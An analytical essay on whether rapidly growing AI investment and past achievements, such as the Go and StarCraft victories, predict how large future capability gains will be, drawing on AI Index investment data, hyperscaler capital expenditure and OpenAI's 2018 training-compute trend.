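# AI investment growth and whether past achievements predict the scale of future capability gains

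## The argument from past progress and rising investment

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people normally do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or choosing a move in a game. Most current AI systems learn these tasks through training, which adjusts the numbers (called parameters) in a mathematical function (called a model) until its outputs match examples or earn good scores. For most of the field's history, few people worked on AI, and they had little money. In the second half of the 2010s, companies and investors put in much more, and over the same years AI systems beat professional players at Go, poker and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Many observers inferred that the new investment would bring much larger gains, since the field had already achieved so much with so few resources.

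Max Roser published the clearest version of this argument in 2023, in Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems became steadily more powerful over the past decades.
2. For most of that time the field had little money and few researchers.
3. Both have since grown greatly; corporate investment in 2021 was about thirty times its level eight years earlier.
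4. More money and more researchers bring more progress.
5. Therefore AI will continue to become more powerful in the coming decades.

Roser supports his claim that resources have grown with charts of investment, publications, conference attendance, PhD graduates and demand for AI skills. He gives almost no argument that more resources bring more progress, beyond crediting the larger resources with the rapid advances of the preceding few years. He is also modest about what he has established, calling the growth in resources "one reason" for his expectation.

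Holden Karnofsky had made a related point in 2016 in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, published by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy. He was discussing surveys that asked AI researchers when very advanced systems would arrive. He worried that researchers answering off the cuff might project past progress forward without accounting for how much more money and interest the field now attracted. Their forecasts might then be too late, because the past progress came from a smaller field. Karnofsky did not estimate the size of this effect, and he also listed reasons the forecasts might be too early, including that people who answer such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology.

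### Direction, scale and timing

Roser concludes only that AI will become more powerful by some amount over some decades. This is a fairly safe inference, because it holds as long as extra resources produce any improvement and nothing else sets the field back. The claim that much larger gains will follow is about scale, so it also depends on how much capability each extra unit of input adds and whether that return is falling. When the gains will reach ordinary use is a separate question.

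A hypothetical example shows how much future gains depend on the capability produced by each increase in input. If every tenfold rise in input produces one equal step of capability, a thirtyfold rise produces about 1.5 steps, because the base-10 logarithm of 30 is about 1.5. If the first step requires a tenfold rise and the next a further hundredfold rise, the same thirtyfold rise produces about 1.25 steps. If each step requires only a doubling, it produces nearly five. Roser's premises and conclusion are true in all three cases, but the largest gain is about four times the smallest.

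The example also shows that the level of spending and its growth have different effects. Under the tenfold rule, a field that raises its spending thirtyfold and then holds it there gets its 1.5 steps and nothing further from spending alone. More steps would require another multiplication of the budget, cheaper chips, or better methods. An unusually high level of investment today is therefore weaker evidence about the coming decades than it looks, because long-run progress depends on whether the inputs can keep multiplying.

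"So far on so little" describes the average return on AI investment, which is all the capability gained so far divided by all the money spent. The effect of new investment depends on the marginal return, which is the capability added by the next dollar. That could be lower than the average if researchers have already used the ideas that were cheapest to develop. It could also be higher, because some abilities may appear only in models above a certain size, which earlier researchers could not afford to build. The fact that past progress was cheap does not show which is more likely.

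In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly distinguishes progress per year from progress per unit of resource. A field can advance very quickly each year because its budgets are multiplying, even while each further improvement costs more than the one before. Yearly progress alone doesn't show whether this is happening or whether the field is getting more from each dollar.

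Recent versions of the argument acknowledge that it doesn't establish how large future gains will be. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, argues that the main inputs to AI progress are set to keep growing until at least 2028, so readers should expect major further gains. It then adds, "We don't know how large they'll be". To estimate their size, the article extrapolates test scores. This approach seems right, because growing inputs support an expectation of improvement, but estimating its size requires a measured relationship between inputs and results.

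### From money to compute and researchers

Investment turns into useful products in several steps. Companies spend money on computing power and researchers, these produce capability, and someone puts that capability to use. An error at any step carries through to the end.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express the relationship between spending on computing and AI performance as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is p = A(H(i)). Here i is the dollars a developer spends on computing for training, H converts dollars into arithmetic operations, A converts operations into performance, and p is the resulting performance. H improves as chips perform more operations per dollar, and A improves as researchers find better methods, so the same budget buys more performance each year. The formula has no separate term for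 spending on researchers, but much of what their salaries buy is improvement in A.

A model's *training compute* is the number of operations used to train it, measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) explains one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. (FLOP is a total, while FLOP/s is a speed, in operations per second.) Totals like these grow roughly exponentially over long periods, so people usually describe their growth by a *doubling time*, the time they take to double. A quantity that grows thirtyfold in eight years doubles nearly five times, or about once every 20 months. Doubling times make trends easy to compare, but they are based on the assumption that growth was steady, and a few unusual years at either end of a short record can change them considerably.

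Rising investment can fail to buy proportionally more compute and research if prices rise too. If chip factories cannot expand as fast as budgets do, or if companies bid against each other for the same few hundred specialists, part of the new money buys the old quantity at a higher price. Roser acknowledges that there is no price index for the goods and services AI investment pays for, so he adjusts his figures with the US Consumer Price Index. The adjusted figures show the size of the investments relative to other things the money could have bought, but not how much AI research or computing it did buy. They could overstate or understate that amount, since the cost of training a given AI system has fallen fast.

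Financial records can therefore show little more than how quickly spending grew and who was spending. Records of training compute are unaffected by prices because they count operations. But they also measure an input, and a model trained with an enormous number of FLOP can still be mediocre.

### From compute and researchers to capability

According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), developers build bigger systems by increasing compute, training data and the number of parameters together. They also improve their methods. Hernandez and Brown (2020) measure this improvement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* by comparing how much compute it takes to reach the same performance in different years. If a task that once took 100 units of compute now takes 20, *algorithmic efficiency* has improved fivefold.

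Gains in compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply. A developer with ten times the compute and methods five times as efficient can do what would have taken fifty times the compute under the old methods. The product of compute and algorithmic efficiency is called *effective compute*. It is convenient because it puts chips, budgets and better methods on one scale, but it has at least three weaknesses that matter for any claim about the size of future gains.

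- The figure depends on the yardstick. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that any definition of effective compute has to pick a measure of performance, and a different measure would give a different number for the same model.
- An improvement may be worth more at one size of model than at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) handles this with a function, f(C): a new method with C/f(C) units of compute matches an old method with C units. If f(C) were the same for every C, one multiplier would describe the improvement. If it grows with C, a multiplier that someone measured on large models overstates the help to small ones, and part of the apparent progress in methods is really a by-product of scale.
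- Researchers may get better at reproducing old abilities cheaply much faster than they get better at creating new ones. Effective compute, as *GATE* (2025) notes, does not distinguish the two. The argument from past progress is about new abilities.

Capability is harder to measure than any of this. Pilz et al. use "performance" for a direct technical measure, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word, and "capability" for the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance tends to improve smoothly, but capabilities may arrive abruptly and are harder to predict, so even a good forecast of performance may not show what a system will be able to do.

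In practice, researchers rely on benchmarks and milestones to track progress. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which they score and compare systems. A *milestone* is a single publicly recognised achievement, such as the Go program AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Unlike milestones, benchmarks yield a series of numbers, but equal gains in score do not always represent equal progress. Hernandez and Brown observe that a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than one from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five percentage points, but the first cuts the errors about five-hundredfold, while the second cuts them by slightly less than half. The "equal steps" of the invented example are therefore a real simplification, because the field has no agreed unit in which one step of capability equals another.

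A milestone is even less informative. It shows that a system reached a certain level of performance on a certain date, but not how steadily the field had been improving or what resources the final gains took. A milestone becomes useful when compared with earlier measurements to see whether a careful observer could have predicted it. If so, it was part of an existing trend and adds little to it. If not, it is still unclear whether a better method or a bigger budget produced it.

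Many of the game-winning systems learned through *reinforcement learning* and *self-play*. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward when the outcome is good, and the training process makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In self-play, the system's opponents are copies of itself, so they improve at the same rate as it does. Each game ends in a clear result, which the training process uses to determine which moves to encourage. A developer with enough computers can generate as many games as it likes without collecting any from people. Few other activities let developers turn compute into experience almost directly.

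A shortage of data can also keep capability from rising with compute. The formula that Pilz and his co-authors give assumes that the developer has enough training data. Without it, additional compute goes into training repeatedly on the same material. Scaling experiments are the most direct way to find out how much performance improves with compute. Researchers train a family of models of different sizes, measure the error of each, and fit a formula, called a *scaling law*, that relates the error to compute, model size or data. In principle, this gives the rate of conversion between compute and performance that Roser's argument lacks. However, it applies only to one measure of performance and to the range of sizes tested, and using it beyond that range requires assuming that the curve keeps its shape.

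### From capability to deployment

*Deployment* is the regular use of a system outside tests and demonstrations. A capable system may not be deployed because it is unreliable. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chore that takes 20 steps, such as finding and booking a hotel. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the chore about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A system can therefore perform impressively in a demonstration and still be too unreliable for anyone to pay for, and a later improvement that looks minor on a benchmark can make it worth having. Laws, habits and customers' preference for dealing with a person add delays unrelated to the technology.

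So usefulness may grow faster or slower than capability. Ord argues that each technical improvement takes a great deal of compute, but he allows that the effects on the world may grow much faster than the technical measures. If they do, returns could fall in the laboratory while rising in the economy. Records of deployed systems are relevant here, especially to timing, because they show how long it took to get from a first success to ordinary use. But they are a biased sample, because they contain little about systems that never left the laboratory.

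Deployment also feeds back into spending, because revenue pays for more computers. So when a company's compute and revenue rise together, the correlation alone does not show which caused the other. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord suggests it is more likely that growing revenue determines how much compute the company can afford than that compute produces the revenue.

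Economic models try to handle all the conversions at once. Modelers write an equation for each one, choose values for the returns, and calculate what a given path of spending would lead to. This helps show which assumption a conclusion depends on, such as whether research gets harder as a field matures, but the values have to come from outside the model. Graded forecasts are a cruder check, but they compare what people predicted from the trends they could see with what then happened. They therefore test reasoning from past progress as a whole, without anyone having to know which conversion went wrong. The forecasts must be precise enough to be wrong. "AI will become more powerful" would have been correct in almost any decade since the 1950s, and a forecaster who said only that would have learned nothing about the size of the gains.

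## What the investment figures show

The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), adds up the money that flows into AI companies around the world. Its total, *corporate AI investment*, has four parts. Private investment is what venture capital and private equity funds put into AI companies. Mergers and acquisitions are purchases of whole companies, minority stakes are purchases of part of one, and public offerings are sales of shares on a stock market. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these totals, with no adjustment for inflation:

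| Year | Corporate AI investment (billions of US dollars) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.57 | |
| 2014 | 19.04 | +31% |
| 2015 | 25.43 | +34% |
| 2016 | 33.82 | +33% |
| 2017 | 53.72 | +59% |
| 2018 | 79.62 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.27 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.87 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.73 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.25 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.00 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.02 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.69 | +130% |

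Investment grew by a factor of 4.06 between 2015 and 2019, the years of the game victories. That is an average of 42% a year, or a doubling about every two years.

The growth rate is very different over other periods. The 2021 total was about 25 times the 2013 total, the 2023 total about 14 times, and the 2025 total about 40 times. From the 2021 peak to 2025, growth averaged only 13% a year, and all of it came in 2025.

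Roser's article in Our World in Data gives a thirtyfold rise in AI investment over the eight years to 2021, after adjusting for inflation. Current figures give a lower multiple of about 21 after adjusting for the rise in US consumer prices of about 16% over the same period. These multiples are very sensitive to the small starting figure. If the 2013 total had been $12 billion instead of $14.57 billion, the multiple would be thirty before adjusting for inflation.

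The correction lowers the expected gain only from about 1.5 steps to 1.3 under the earlier rule that each tenfold rise in input adds one step of capability. It would remove nearly a third of the gain if capability rose in direct proportion to money.

### Why counts of the same year disagree

Published totals for AI investment in 2019 range from about $40 billion to $103 billion. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, found nearly $40 billion of disclosed investment across more than 3,100 deals. It counted venture capital, private equity and acquisitions, but only for companies not listed on a stock exchange. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) gave over $70 billion, which also included public offerings and minority stakes, although its data stopped in the autumn. The 2026 edition puts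 the 2019 total at $103.27 billion.

Part of the gap comes from deals with no public price. Researchers can either estimate the value of these deals or count them as zero, which makes the total too low. CSET thought the undisclosed deals might double its figure. According to Our World in Data, which republishes a later version of CSET's data, the estimates use the median value of similar deals. This works reasonably well for ordinary deals but can badly understate a very large one. Missing deals distort the level of investment more than its growth, as long as the missing share stays about the same from year to year.

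The definition of an AI company is probably a bigger problem. Perrault and colleagues admit that there is no agreed way to label AI investment, and that a start-up in the data might produce AI, merely use it, or have nothing to do with it. Their chart jumped in 2014 because it included the stock market listing of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. That listing raised more than $20 billion, more than the 2026 edition reports for all AI investment in 2014, so that edition must have dropped it.

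In its later data, CSET identifies AI companies by keywords and industry tags, which can miss some real AI companies and include some doubtful ones. Measured investment can also rise when companies start describing their existing products as AI, even if nobody has spent more on the technology. CSET names hype as a source of uncertainty in its count, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the growth comes from relabelling.

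Later editions also revise the figures for earlier years, sometimes by a large amount. Stanford HAI's summary of the 2021 edition put total investment in 2020 at $67.9 billion, up 40% on the year before. The 2026 edition gives $221.87 billion for 2020, more than three times as much. Tech Brew's *AI investment more than doubled to $93.5 billion in 2021* (2022) reported the 2022 edition's figure for private investment alone, and the current figure for that year is $145.4 billion. Some deals are added to databases late, and when a company turns to AI, its earlier funding may be added to the totals. These effects seem too small to explain a tripling, so a change in what the database counts is more likely.

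Comparisons between years are therefore reliable only within one edition. The 2021 edition reported that investment rose 40% in 2020, which implies a 2019 total of about $48 billion, well below the "over $70 billion" reported in the 2019 edition. Taking each year's figure from the report published closest to it would suggest that investment fell slightly in 2020, while the 2026 edition shows it more than doubling that year.

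Inflation is a smaller problem for the late 2010s. US consumer prices rose about 8% between 2015 and 2019, which reduces the fourfold increase to about 3.8-fold. But it is easy to mix adjusted and unadjusted series by mistake. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) uses CSET's data for 2016 to 2025 in constant 2021 dollars and includes estimates for undisclosed deals, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the AI Index's unadjusted ones.

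### What the totals count and leave out

Acquisitions are a poor measure of the resources going into AI. When one company buys another for $10 billion, the money goes to the previous owners. The buyer may later fund the research, but the purchase itself doesn't pay for chips or researchers. Acquisitions made up $214.44 billion of the 2025 total, or 37%. They also make the figures vary sharply from year to year, because a few deals account for so much of the value. In the 2019 edition, acquisitions were just over 4% of deals but more than 40% of the money.

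The totals also leave out what large companies spend on their own AI work. Google owned DeepMind, which built AlphaGo and the StarCraft II system AlphaStar, so the totals exclude the computing for AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned through self-play. An argument from past progress that divides the period's achievements by its recorded investment would therefore credit that investment with results it did not fund.

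The investment figures also leave out most government money. Stanford HAI estimates that Chinese state-backed investment funds invested $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, compared with $131.8 billion of recorded private investment in China from 2013 to 2025. US public spending was much smaller in the late 2010s. Perrault and colleagues expected the federal government to invest about $5 billion in AI research and development in fiscal 2020.

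*Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead estimates public and private investment in European Union countries from the assets and capabilities that AI needs. This is closer to what the argument requires because it covers what the money bought, but the paper has no global data series for the late 2010s.

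### Where the late-2010s money went

Most of the start-up money went to companies with a particular product in mind. In Perrault and colleagues' breakdown of January 2018 to October 2019, self-driving vehicles received the most, at $7.7 billion, or 9.9% of the total. Drug discovery and cancer therapy received $4.7 billion, as did facial recognition, followed by video content at $3.6 billion and fraud detection and finance at $3.1 billion. Together these five areas received about 30% of the money. The rest went to many other uses, including shop technology, chatbots and industrial automation.

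These companies were mostly trying to make AI useful in one industry at a time, so their funding is weak evidence of how much money was available for more general research. In 2025, by contrast, a category combining AI infrastructure, models, research and governance received $143.2 billion, about 42% of all private AI investment. The share of investment that went to building large models was therefore probably higher in 2025 than in 2019, which would mean that funding for that purpose grew faster than the total.

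The United States received $25.2 billion, or 64%, of the money that CSET could trace in 2019. CSET estimates that disclosed investment in Chinese AI companies roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017, then fell almost to its 2015 level by 2019. Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, which uses CSET's analysis, describes little net growth in China over the four years, even though investment in the rest of the world grew strongly.

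Perrault and colleagues, by contrast, found that a few Chinese companies raised exceptionally large sums in 2018, which brought China closer to the United States. In the year to July 2019, they counted $16.6 billion invested in 486 Chinese start-ups and $19.8 billion in 1,749 American ones. The figures may differ because of whether a few giant companies are counted as AI companies. Either way, the smooth-looking world total hid a large national reversal, and anyone who projected China's growth forward in 2017 would have been badly wrong within two years.

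### Whether money leads or follows capability

Roser treats investment as a cause of progress. It could also be an effect, because people tend to fund a technology after they have seen it work. The dates of the best-known AI systems provide a rough test.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Investment grew 33% that year, about the same as in the two years before, then 59% in 2017 and 48% in 2018. We would expect this pattern if the match impressed investors and they took some time to act. But China's boom happened in the same period, and we can't separate its effect from the match's using yearly totals. AlphaGo may also have contributed to the boom.

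Corporate AI investment fell about 44% between 2021 and 2023, the steepest fall in the series. Over the same period, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 in 2022, released the chatbot ChatGPT that November, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. These systems persuaded much of the public to take AI seriously, so this case looks worse than the previous one for the idea that investment drives progress.

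This is good evidence against the simple argument that capability rises and falls with the same year's investment, but I don't think it is much evidence against the broader claim that money matters. Acquisitions fell from $175.36 billion to $82.26 billion, which accounts for 58% of the drop in total investment. Private investment, which gives companies new money to spend, fell by 28%. Even after the drop, total investment in 2023 was nearly twice its 2019 level.

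Investment also takes time to produce results. A company that raises money in 2021 may spend it in 2022 on a model released in 2023, so the investment peak could have helped pay for the advances that followed. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. A single training run also costs a small fraction of these totals, so one well-funded company can move ahead while total investment in the field shrinks.

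Investment does seem to have followed gains in capability after ChatGPT's launch. Private AI investment passed its 2021 peak in 2024, and total AI investment did so in 2025. The companies that run the largest data centres responded sooner. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that their spending and the capacity they added each quarter had "ballooned" since the launch.

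Much of the computing infrastructure that AI developers used was built before the chatbot boom. Voronoi, a data graphics site, puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the four companies quadrupled their spending in five years, largely to sell cloud computing. AI developers could then rent capacity that other customers had helped to pay for. In this case, the investment came before the gains in capability, even though much of it was not meant for AI.

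Timing alone cannot show whether investment led to a breakthrough, because investors who foresee one will put money in beforehand whether or not the money helps. Cheaper chips may also drive both investment and progress, since they make AI systems better and AI companies more attractive. Low interest rates raise investment in technology companies regardless of their research. The thirteen yearly totals, which include one large boom and one large slump, are far too few to separate these explanations. Better evidence would trace particular sums of money to the computers bought with them and the models that ran on those computers.

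Investment and AI capability most likely each increase the other, which weakens the argument from past progress. If impressive results attracted much of the investment, then the growth in investment partly reflects those results, and citing both as separate reasons to expect progress counts some of the evidence twice. The process can also reverse, as it did after earlier funding booms, when disappointing results led funders to withdraw.

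### Capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026

*Capital expenditure* (capex) is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Large technology companies' capex is the biggest part of the internal spending that deal totals leave out. *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, from Charles Fitzgerald's blog Platformonomics, puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $416 billion in 2025, up 66% from $251 billion in 2024.

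Investment has grown even faster in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026, *Follow the CAPEX*) puts it at more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. Microsoft's quarterly figure in the table comes from Chittum (2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), and the others from Fitzgerald.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 ($bn) | Plan for 2026, as of January ($bn) | Plan for 2026, as of October ($bn) |
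|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

If the companies keep to these plans, their capex will rise by 73% to 78% in a year. That is well above the 42% annual growth in corporate AI investment during the late 2010s, and it starts from a far larger base.

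Capex figures also have definition problems, though smaller ones. For the first nine months of 2026, Fitzgerald gives over $515 billion, while *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish news report, gives $496.7 billion. The difference probably comes mostly from finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit, which Fitzgerald includes. Other figures plainly conflict. The 2026 AI Index reports that Google spent more than $150 billion in 2025, but Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* gives $91.45 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The lower figure fits much better with the four-company total.

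To get around the differences in definition, the research institute Epoch AI took cash purchases and new finance leases directly from the companies' regulatory filings. Its *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* adds Oracle to the other four companies and finds that together they spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the quarters from spring 2023 to the end of 2025 and estimated growth of 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. If that trend continued, the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026. The latest plans of the four companies come close to that without Oracle.

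Capex tracks compute better than deal totals do because it pays for the machines themselves. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest went to data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest spenders owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Money that an AI developer raises in a deal, by contrast, may sit in the bank for a year before the developer spends it on salaries, advertising and rented computers. The rent helps to pay for another company's capex, so adding deal totals to capex would count some money twice.

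Still, a 75% rise in capex does not mean a 75% rise in the compute available for training. The companies don't disclose how much of their spending is for AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put the share at roughly 75% for 2026, and Amazon's total also covers its retail business. Chip prices and performance also change from year to year, and construction takes time. Chittum reports that Microsoft's third-quarter capex was below analysts' forecasts partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

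Most of the world's AI compute is not used to train the most advanced models. Epoch AI concludes that the leading developers probably use less than half of it. These developers could therefore increase their training compute faster than the world total grows by taking a larger share, but only until their share is already large.

The companies are also running out of cash to fund this growth themselves. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's estimate that capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The estimate was about right. According to the Turkish report, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had $498 billion in operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $496.7 billion on capex. A year earlier, operating cash flow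 exceeded capex by $144.3 billion.

The four companies can keep increasing their spending by borrowing or selling shares, and Alphabet has already raised $85 billion from investors. But further growth in spending now depends more on what lenders and shareholders expect from AI. Amazon and Google both plan to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars together that year. That would be growth of 35% to 39%, about half the rate of 2026.

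## The 2018 training compute trend and what happened after it

Records of training compute avoid most of the problems with the investment figures, and each total covers a single model. The best-known record, *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, was published by OpenAI in May 2018 and estimated the training compute of 15 AI systems. It found a 300,000-fold rise between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. The compute used to train the largest systems had doubled every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. Over the same five years, Moore's law (the tendency of chips to double in power about every two years) would have produced about a sixfold rise.

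Amodei and Hernandez thought this growth could continue, and others estimated when it would become unaffordable and what it might make possible before then. Most of the dates they gave have now passed, so we can compare their forecasts with what developers did.

### How OpenAI estimated training compute

Amodei and Hernandez used two methods. In the first, they worked out how many operations a model performs on one training example and multiplied by the number of examples it processed. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times. Each image took 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, and each step counts as two operations. Training takes about three times as many operations as simply running the model, because the computer also has to work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter. The total is therefore:

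1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

In the second method, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, then by a guess at how much of that speed the chips really achieved. AlexNet's developers had reported five to six days of training on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Each could manage 0.00158 petaflop/s at best, and Amodei and Hernandez assumed it averaged a third of that:

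2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI's published results for the two methods are 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, after some rounding.

The methods agree less well for some other systems. For one that searched automatically for good network designs, they gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez checked most of their figures with the researchers who built the systems, and aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. Errors of this size hardly affect the trend. If the AlphaGo Zero estimate were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the doubling time would still be between about 3.1 and 3.7 months.

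The choice of systems matters more, because OpenAI picked results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to make an estimate. The list therefore leaves out important work that needed little compute. The most influential result of 2017 was the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's total.

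### What OpenAI predicted

In OpenAI's cautious forecast, Amodei and Hernandez wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", and that the trend could last for several more years. Better chips had helped, but most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. The world was spending about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, and they estimated that the largest training runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars to buy. They also said that cost and physics would eventually limit the growth, but that past trends couldn't show when.

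Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was less cautious. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018 that the company expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware. Doubling every 3.4 months, training compute would have grown roughly 200,000-fold by mid-2023.

In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended the record back to 1959 and found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012. AI winters, when funders lost interest in the field, seemed to have had little effect on this trend. That is weak evidence that progress would continue through a fall in investment, because the addendum drew on ten older papers and OpenAI claimed only to have the right order of magnitude for each. A tenfold error equals more than six years of growth at the old rate, so a winter could have delayed training compute by several years without showing up in the data.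 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to larger budgets, so a funding slump would probably slow that growth more today than it did in the 1970s.

### When the trend would become unaffordable

Two months after OpenAI's analysis, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) used a starting cost, a growth rate and a maximum budget to calculate how long anyone could afford to keep the trend going.

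Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, based on two rough estimates. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. At the prices Google charged outside customers, the final training run would also have cost $35 million. Carey thought Google's own costs were about a tenth of that, which suggested $3 million for the final run and $3–10 million for the whole project.

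Compute was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of each operation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (The calculation contains a small slip, which treats 0.97 years per tenfold rise as 0.97 tenfold rises per year. The corrected range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings the limits forward by only a few months.)

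For private companies, Carey set the maximum at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. The cost of the largest experiment would reach that in 3.5 to 4.5 years, or by early 2023 at the latest. For the US government, the maximum was $200 billion, which would take 5 to 6 years to reach. That is about 1% of the country's annual output and comparable to peak spending on the Manhattan Project. A thousandfold improvement in specialised chips would add another three or four years. Carey presented these as upper bounds, since companies might lose interest in larger experiments much sooner.

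The $10 million estimate for the largest experiment is equal to about 0.02% of corporate AI investment in 2017, which was $53.7 billion and didn't include internal spending of this kind. A developer could therefore have increased its largest training run a hundredfold without visibly changing the field's total investment.

### What the growth said about progress so far

Carey also asked what the trend might achieve before it ended. One benchmark was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for the first 18 years of life. Estimates of the brain's computation vary enormously, but the median in Carey's source was 10^18 operations a second. Eighteen years at that rate comes to about 6.6 million petaflop/s-days, or 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years, by early 2022. Carey reasoned that a system with that much compute, similar data and a learning algorithm as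 efficient as the brain's should be able to learn roughly what an 18-year-old can.

This comparison is too imprecise to predict a date. The lowest estimate of the brain's computation gives a total of 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed. The highest gives 7 × 10^13, and training would have become unaffordable before the trend reached that level. The comparison also depends mostly on the condition about the algorithm, and nobody knew how far existing methods were from meeting it.

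Ben Garfinkel drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same trend. According to *On AI and Compute*, he argued that on learning that a huge increase in compute had driven the progress they had seen, people should lower their estimate of how much each further increase would achieve. He also argued that progress couldn't continue at the same pace because compute couldn't keep growing so fast.

Garfinkel's argument is a serious problem for the claim that AI had come "so far on so little". Budgets were small in 2017, but the compute used in the largest systems had grown 300,000-fold in five years. If each tenfold rise in compute produces one step of capability, the gains from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero amount to about 5.5 steps. Repeating those gains would take another 300,000-fold rise, and small budgets only mean that developers could afford the first part of it. But the argument assumes that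 compute caused most of the progress, which the compute record can't establish.

### The apparent slowdown

By 2021 the trend seemed to have stopped. Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's list and argued that growth had stalled almost as soon as OpenAI published its analysis. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports his main comparison, which is that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. Other estimates put the ratio at nearly two. On either estimate, the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled in about three years, while the 2018 trend would have produced at least nine doublings.

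In *AI and Compute*, a CSET report with the same title as OpenAI's analysis, Lohn and Musser (2022) made a broader case for a slowdown. At Google's advertised prices, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450. If the trend continued, the largest model would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than the annual output of the United States by June 2026. Even if the compute available for a dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US annual output only 11 months later, in May 2027.

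Chip supply would run out even earlier. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. If the trend continued, training a single model by the end of 2025 would require all the chips in the world's data centres for three years. Very large models also had to be split across hundreds of chips, which spent a growing share of their time passing results to one another. Lohn and Musser considered this communication arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

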